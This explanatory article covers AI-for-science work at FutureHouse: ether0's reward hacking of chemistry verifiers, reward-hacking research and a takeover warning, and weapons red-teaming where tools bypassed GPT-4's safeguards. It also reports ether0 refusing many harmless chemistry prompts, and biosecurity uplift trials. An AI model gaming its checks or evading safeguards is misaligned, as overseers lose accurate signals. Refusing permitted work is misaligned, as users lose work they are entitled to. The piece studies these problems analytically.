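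White found himself asking "why am I doing this?" as he built the catalogue. His paper with Narayanan argues that science may suit this kind of training because "it is often straightforward to assess the quality of a solution", while designing a solution is hard. Assessment is straightforward for a chemist with a sample of the molecule and a laboratory, but it was much less so for the programs used in the chemist's place. For retrosynthesis, another machine-learning model predicted whether the proposed reaction would give the right product, and a similar model estimated how well a molecule would dissolve. These two tasks supply more than a quarter of the problems, so for a good part of its training ether0 was learning to satisfy predictions rather than measurements.

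*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. ether0 is consistent with this, because one of the conditions is that the check must closely track the quality of the solution. But it shows how easily someone can wrongly think they have met that condition. Counting atoms is fast, easy and objective, but the count turned out to have little to do with whether the molecule was any good.

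White's list of verifiers he trusts includes software tests, which may seem odd given the examples above. How he uses a check probably matters more than what kind of check it is, because one that is good enough for filtering can still fail as a reward. Robin used literature and data only to filter its ideas, and nobody had trained it to get ideas past the filter. Training rewarded ether0 for passing its check, and hundreds of thousands of problems gave the model many chances to find the check's gaps.

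### What people reward

White and Rodriques spent many of their meetings arguing about scientific taste, the judgement of which questions and results are interesting or important. Eventually they had their agents write hypotheses and asked people to choose the ones they liked, an approach White called "the dumbest thing". AI companies train chatbots on similar preferences.

It didn't work well. The raters paid attention to a hypothesis's tone, how many specific facts and figures it contained and whether the experiment was feasible. They mostly ignored how the world would change if the hypothesis were true or if it were false, which was what White wanted them to judge. A model trained on their choices would presumably have learned to write confident, detailed proposals for feasible experiments of no great importance. This is much the same problem as the nitrogen chains, except that here the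 faulty check was human judgement.

FutureHouse paused the work and came back to it with Kosmos. White's newer idea is to collect the signal at the end of the process. A user reads the finished discoveries and downloads one, or runs the experiment that Kosmos suggests, and the system traces this success back to the hypothesis that started it. He presents this as an alternative to human preferences. The experiment does offer an alternative, but a download still reflects a human preference. A reader who likes a confident tone in a hypothesis will probably like it in a report too, although the report also gives the reader some results to consider.

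Some aspects of taste, such as whether a result is exciting, may also be impossible to test by experiment. White gives the example of research on a particular worm. It may lead to new genes and medicines, but people also study the worm because their careers depend on it and their colleagues want to read about it.

### Experts and the eye drug

White's confidence in experiments comes largely from Robin's study of dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which debris builds up in the eye faster than cells can clear it. The team asked eye specialists which of the hypotheses were most likely to lead to a treatment. The specialists roughly agreed on a top ten, White said, but beyond that their opinions were "kind of noise", and their favourite wasn't the one that succeeded.

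In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) report that the system of that name suggested helping the retina's support cells to swallow more debris, then suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cultured cells. A drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK did well in the first round, and ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme, did better in the next. A follow-up experiment that Robin proposed found that a gene for a pump that removes fats was more active in the treated cells. The laboratory work took about four weeks.

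This is a success for the cycle of proposing and testing, but it's weak evidence against the experts because it covers only one disease and one winning idea. The specialists were thinking about how to treat patients, while the experiments measured what cells did in a dish, and a hypothesis that did worse in the dish might still be the better treatment. White says only that the results were less correlated with human opinion than he had expected. He also thinks a language model can now filter out bad hypotheses about as well as an expert, so he accepts judgement as a first filter but objects to letting it pick the winner. Google's AI co-scientist, a system he admires, relies more heavily on judgement and has language models rank hypotheses against each other in a tournament.

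Critics on X also disputed the claim by Ghareeb and colleagues that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. They found a master's thesis, from 2012 by White's recollection, that suggested the mechanism on about page 38. White thinks the thesis has a typo and means the wet form, but he conceded that there may be "one reported example of it in the past". One line in an old thesis does little to weaken the experiment, which can show that a drug works on cells but not that nobody had thought of it before. It matters more for the literature search, which was supposed to establish whether an idea was new.

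### How often Kosmos is right

Kosmos's reports mix several kinds of claim, which Mitchener and colleagues (2025) score separately in the Kosmos technical report. Scientists evaluated a sample of statements and judged 79.4 percent of them accurate overall.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which interprets and combines findings | 57.9% |

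When Honicky asked about a figure of "50 some percent", White correctly identified it as the score for interpretation but remembered it as "52 or 55, whatever it is", a little below the published number. He explained that Kosmos might call a result a novel and exciting discovery, but the evaluators would find it uninteresting or disagree with the interpretation.

Honicky worried that a laboratory would be acting on the equivalent of a coin toss. White answered that 50 percent is "actually pretty good", because most experiments have more than two possible outcomes. He has a point, since a list of ideas of which half are right would be valuable in a field where most ideas fail. But the score measures how often people agreed with Kosmos's interpretation of its evidence, which doesn't show how often an experiment would come out as predicted. White also doesn't separate wrong conclusions from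 merely dull ones, and the difference would matter a great deal to a drug company. Readers are most likely to act on the synthesis, which is the weakest category, because it explains what a report's findings mean.

Data analysis is a limited check because analysts can reasonably make different choices. FutureHouse's BixBench tests agents on analyses of biological data. White said in January that scores were reaching 60 to 70 percent, and that human analysts agree with each other only about 70 percent of the time. Some of Edison's customers refuse to impute data (fill in missing values with estimates) and others do it routinely, so Edison adjusts its agents to suit.

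He finds even less agreement in medicinal chemistry. Someone who had worked with a contract laboratory told him about a customer that refused any compound containing boron because a drug programme had once failed with a molecule that contained it.

If people agree only 70 percent of the time, an agent that scores 70 percent may be near the highest score the test can meaningfully give. But the agent isn't necessarily as good as the people, because the score doesn't distinguish disagreements over judgement calls from plain mistakes. Two competent analysts can disagree on a judgement call, while an agent can reach the same score by getting the judgement calls right and making plain mistakes elsewhere.

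### Sources, repeats and experiments

White's first remedy is to record where every claim comes from. Robin extended PaperQA's page citations to data analysis, so readers can trace a result to the line of Python code that produced it. This makes errors much easier to find. It helps least with interpretation, because a conclusion can be wrong even when every cited fact is correct. It also gives little information about where an idea came from. When Anderson asked about the origin of the ripasudil hypothesis, White said it was "basically enumeration", meaning that Robin had listed many possibilities and this one survived.

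He also proposes having an agent analyse the same data many times, perhaps 100, which few human teams could do. The user can then take the consensus or see which choices change the answer. White uses this to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy data and can't be removed by more analysis, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the choice of method, such as whether to impute missing values. This is probably his most practical suggestion. Its weakness is that 100 runs of one agent are not independent, so any systematic error in the underlying model will also appear in the consensus.

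The remaining check is the experiment, which is independent of the model's tendencies. Anderson objected that in biology hypotheses are easy to generate but expensive to test, so a company that spends a hundredth of its money on each test can't test everything. White's answer was to filter hypotheses hard beforehand, using the literature and existing data such as biobanks, which hold health and genetic records from large numbers of people. These checks are weaker than the experiment, which he trusts most, but in practice they determine which hypotheses get tested.

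### An engineering problem or a warning

White tells what happened with ether0 as a funny story about engineering. He says that writing a "bulletproof verifier" was really difficult and that several models turned out to be "hacking some other, like, random thing". He doesn't envy the large AI companies that have to do this at a massive scale.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, draws a much more alarming conclusion from the same kind of training. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. White and Christiano agree about this mechanism, but it is an open question whether a model that learns to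 exploit one check becomes more likely to deceive or resist people elsewhere.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that training can directly reward a model for thinking about the limits of its evaluators, and that more capable models can carry out hacks that earlier ones could not. Willison (2026) suspects that training with verifiable rewards is key to explaining an incident in which an experimental OpenAI model accidentally attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If so, a gap in the training checks led to harm outside the training run. Companies can add a second model to watch for cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* predicts that this will catch many obvious cases, but questions how well it will cope with new ones.

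*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, by contrast, describes a model that hacked its rewards but showed no wider misalignment in the tests its developers ran, and whose reasoning never became malicious. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried to train small coding models to exploit faulty tests and found that the models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless a prompt told them to look for exploits. ether0 hacked its rewards without such a prompt, probably because a clump of nitrogens is an easier way to reach the right atom count than a sensible molecule, so it didn't have to discover a separate trick.

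ether0 can't settle the matter. It answers chemistry questions with molecules and reactions, its training didn't include the use of tools, and it can no longer hold a conversation, so it had little opportunity to deceive anyone or to seek control of anything. Its behaviour needs no explanation beyond the scoring rule: some answers happened to pass, and training made them more common. It would be a mistake to read a plan into that, and equally a mistake to take comfort from the absence of one, because Christiano is talking about much more capable systems that act in the world.

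ether0 does support a narrower part of his worry. Even with a small model and a simple task, patching one gap led straight to the next. The team also needed someone who could see that the answers were bad. White knew at a glance that the nitrogen chains were absurd, but his colleagues had only his word for it, and an article in *Nature* later seemed to prove him wrong. In a field where nobody has that kind of knowledge, a model could keep passing a bad check for a long time.

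## Chemical and biological weapons risk and its oversight

White red-teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI to find out whether it could contribute to chemical or biological weapons, and he changed his mind twice in about four months.

### From GPT-4 to o1

On The Cognitive Revolution, White recalled that the model spooked him at first. He had asked it about a chemical weapon and got numbered steps that looked convincing, and for about a month he thought this would change how companies release models. Then he found that the chemistry was made up, and for the next two months or so he thought that "there's nothing to this".

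His concern came back in late November or early December, when he connected GPT-4 to software that kept track of the atoms. He found that the safety measures OpenAI was building at the time had "no influence whatsoever" once the model worked through tools. Someone who stopped testing in early November would have reported that GPT-4 was harmless, which was roughly true of the model by itself, and would have missed what people could build with it.

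Labenz tested the same model and was alarmed for a different reason. He thought models were improving much faster than the means of controlling them. A chemist can't settle that worry by drawing the structures, because it doesn't depend on whether a particular recipe works.

By the time White tested o1 in 2024, the process was far more systematic. OpenAI already had benchmarks to run, including ProtocolQA, FutureHouse's set of questions about biology lab protocols. White said o1 scored above the human level on ProtocolQA. He spent his own time on wilder ideas that o1 could almost carry out. He judged o1 to be "getting very close" in biology but "still not there" in chemistry.

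White found this strange, because biological sequences are often too long for a model to take in at once. But o1 was good at related tasks, such as recalling the steps of a standard procedure. He expected the next release to be able to plan both chemical syntheses and biological protocols.

### The official reaction to ChemCrow

ChemCrow showed the public that GPT-4 could do real chemistry when it had tools, which White had already seen in private. He told Latent Space that the preprint "set off this crazy storm". By his account, the national security adviser presented it to the president around the time of a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies. White guesses that no other scientific paper has had its own slot in a president's schedule.

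White then visited the White House and met "a lot of three letter agencies I didn't really want to meet". One asked how the work changed the danger from explosives, and another how it changed the time a country would need to build a nuclear weapon. He told them he wasn't really sure.

This story relies on White's own account. On the podcast he could remember only the adviser's first name; the full name, Jake Sullivan, and the briefing's length of 30 minutes come from Latent Space's show notes. White probably heard about the president's schedule second-hand. The agencies' questions are more interesting, because ChemCrow had little to do with nuclear weapons. White says very few people were experts in both AI and science, so officials brought him whatever they were worried about.

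### White's position in January 2026

Honicky asked what the answer to the agencies' questions was. White put it off, and when he returned to the subject, he began by asking how much of this work is "intellectually bottlenecked", meaning how often someone who wants to cause harm fails because they don't know something.

White's answer on whether the models of 2023 helped much with chemical and biological weapons was "basically no". Many organisations had explored these weapons over the decades, and much of the knowledge was already public. The remaining work was physical, or "a lot of like moving material around". He makes the same argument about measurement in biology, where even a clever model doesn't remove the need for laboratory work.

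White said that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are "all a little different", but he discussed only nuclear weapons in any detail. His argument is strongest for these, because a nuclear programme needs heavy industry. It is weaker for biological weapons, because biological material can multiply by itself.

The next worry was tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how people pick up by working in a laboratory. White thinks there is "some risk" here. New groups began writing tests for it, and AI companies responded by making their models refuse such requests or by filtering them. He said people were still discussing open models, which anyone can download and run. He hadn't seen much evidence that AI was helping anyone cause harm faster.

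White now sees a "second wave" of risks. A model might help troubleshoot an experiment while it is under way, or do more of the computational work. Some scenarios that were "too far fetched to consider two years ago" now seem realistic to him, and he doesn't think anyone has solved them. He gave no examples and admitted that this was "very vague". Being vague is sensible on a public podcast, but it means listeners can't judge how serious these risks are.

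White also thinks AI safety neglects mundane kinds of help. AI speeds up paperwork, price estimates and planning for everyone, including people with bad intentions. He pointed out that email does too, which makes it a dual-use technology "to some extent". The comparison makes the problem sound more familiar than it is, because email only carries messages, while an agent can also write them, read the replies and decide what to do next.

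Anderson asked White, who had tested two of OpenAI's models for this risk, whether people should spend more time on it. White answered, "I think my opinion is not formed fully." He said that he gets "waves of angst" about AI and at other times thinks he should mellow out because there is plenty of time. He also remarked that the US government was "maybe taking a slower, less intensive look at safety".

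In March 2025, Rodriques told Duoto that some people assume FutureHouse is building something dangerous, and that he likes to reply that in biology "you have to bring things into the world". This is close to White's point about physical work. But Rodriques added that anyone who can manipulate biology to cure disease "can also create things that are very dangerous". The need for physical work is reassuring only while that work stays hard, and FutureHouse is interested in humanoid robots, which would make it easier.

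### Novices in the laboratory

Anderson argued against alarm more strongly than White did. He suggested that you basically have to be an expert to make such a weapon, and that experts already know how. On that view, AI adds to the risk mainly if it can turn novices into competent laboratory workers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which they describe as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. About half could use the internet but not AI. The rest could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google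 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With just nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so the result supports White less strongly than it first appears to. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than doubled the chance of it.

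Other results hint that AI helped somewhat. In the trial, 69 percent of the people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. The group with AI also had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps that the trial tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that they needed to watch someone's hands. The people with AI thought less of AI by the end than they had in the second week.

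The trial doesn't by itself explain why so many people failed, and White's argument is weakest here. Better models will help if the participants failed because the models misinformed them, but not much if they failed because they were clumsy. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The analysis found that the models often gave wrong advice and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It compared advice, though, and a novice can still ruin an experiment after getting good advice.

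Others at SecureBio think the physical barrier was never very high. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest misuse of biology takes only basic skills, so people in biosecurity shouldn't rely on an attacker's inexperience. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks. It also supports White, because hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, even with the equipment and materials on hand.

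White's answer still looks right for 2023, but it is doubtful as a general rule. Most of the novices failed at the physical work, but wrong information probably stopped some of them too, and information is what improves with each new model.

Anderson's assumption that experts have no use for AI also looks doubtful. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic made public in September, in which scientists used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. The cases don't prove that Claude gave these scientists a new ability, since people often ask chatbots for help with things they could do alone, but they suggest that watching only for novices would be a mistake. Anthropic blocked the chats voluntarily. Gounder, a doctor, points out that there are no legal guardrails against such use, which fits White's impression of the government.

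### What developers now test

OpenAI's tests have moved towards what White called the second wave. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes three of these tests from the model's safety document. One measures how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself in simulation, with harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop new prediction methods for computational biology. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model has to estimate how likely each experiment was to support the hypothesis it tested.

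Bio-Probe comes close to testing White's claim that extra intelligence does little to help people predict experimental results, though 21 results are too few to settle it. None of the three tests involves physical work, and a simulated laboratory has no contamination unless someone programs it in. A high score would therefore show that a model can plan, but not that it can overcome the difficulties of physical lab work, which White sees as the main obstacle.

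*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* has the same limit by design. The 2026 study recruited 10 novices without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one, and gave them written questions, coding tasks and agent tasks. These tasks suit the computational side of White's second wave but don't test laboratory work. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, devotes *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) to how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

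Scientists disagree about how serious the risk is. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that a drug-discovery AI repurposed to find toxic molecules generated 40,000 of them in six hours. It also reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. Both concern and confidence can be reasonable, because turning a list of molecules into a weapon still takes much more work.

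### ether0's safeguards

FutureHouse had to make its own decision about open models when it released ether0 for anyone to download. After the main training, the model would help with unsafe chemistry, so the team added a short final stage of training. They wrote questions that a safe model should refuse, including some that were plainly dangerous and others that looked like ordinary training problems but involved known chemical weapons. They also included harmless questions with alarming words, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse based on the words alone.

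This stage used the same scoring method as the rest of ether0's training, but the team added a ready-made refusal with a score of 1 to each group of answers. Without it, a model that never refuses would score 0 on every answer to a dangerous question, and it learns nothing from a group of equal scores. With four failed answers and one refusal, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The refusal gets an advantage of +2 and each failed answer gets −0.5, so training pushes the model towards refusing.

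According to the model card by Narayanan and colleagues, ether0 was trained to refuse requests about explosives, poisons and chemicals on the first two schedules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In the team's own test, the model refused 80 percent of unsafe questions and kept nearly all its ability in chemistry. Another version of the team's paper doesn't mention this safety training.

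The model also refuses many harmless requests. *MolRGen* (2026), which tests models on designing molecules, reports that ether0 refused at least once on 983 of 1,000 prompts. It refused about 11 percent of attempts to generate a molecule and about 40 percent of requests to predict a property, often because it mistook an ordinary question for a dangerous one. The second figure is a little unfair, since FutureHouse never trained ether0 to answer with numbers. Still, the harmless questions in the safety training evidently didn't prevent enough of these refusals.

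FutureHouse gave another argument for releasing the model, essentially the same as White's. In the launch announcement, Narayanan and colleagues wrote that ether0 has "little to no utility" for tacit knowledge such as setting up a reaction. The model card adds that the structures of toxic compounds are generally known. That is a fair point about known compounds, but ether0's purpose is to design new ones, and for those the argument depends on how hard they are to make.

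Refusals are also a weak safeguard for a model that people run on their own computers. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues that refusal training can plausibly work only where the developer monitors how people use the model. FutureHouse monitors and filters the agents on its own platform, but it can't do that for a model people have downloaded. EleutherAI's alternative is to remove dangerous material from the data a model is first trained on. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open model. FutureHouse couldn't do the same, because it started from a model that Mistral had already trained.

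*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as unsolved across the field. The danger from ether0 itself is probably small, but more because the model can do little outside its narrow tasks than because of its safeguards.

### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by agents

White's remarks about weapons all concern people who misuse AI. Anderson set aside the familiar jokes about robots that turn everything into paperclips and framed the discussion around "a malicious actor using this as a tool". In his answer, White did not discuss whether an agent might act against the people running it.

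White's own plans for automation make that question hard to avoid. His reassurance depends heavily on the need for physical lab work, but he also suggested that an AI scientist could email a contract laboratory, which would do that work for it. Refusal training wouldn't be much protection either, because it screens the user's request, which could be innocent even if the agent then departs from it.

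Limiting what an agent can access would help in both cases. Edison already keeps passwords outside the sandboxes where Kosmos's agents run. Requiring a person to approve every order to an outside laboratory would be a similar limit, though it would lose some of the speed that makes an AI scientist attractive.
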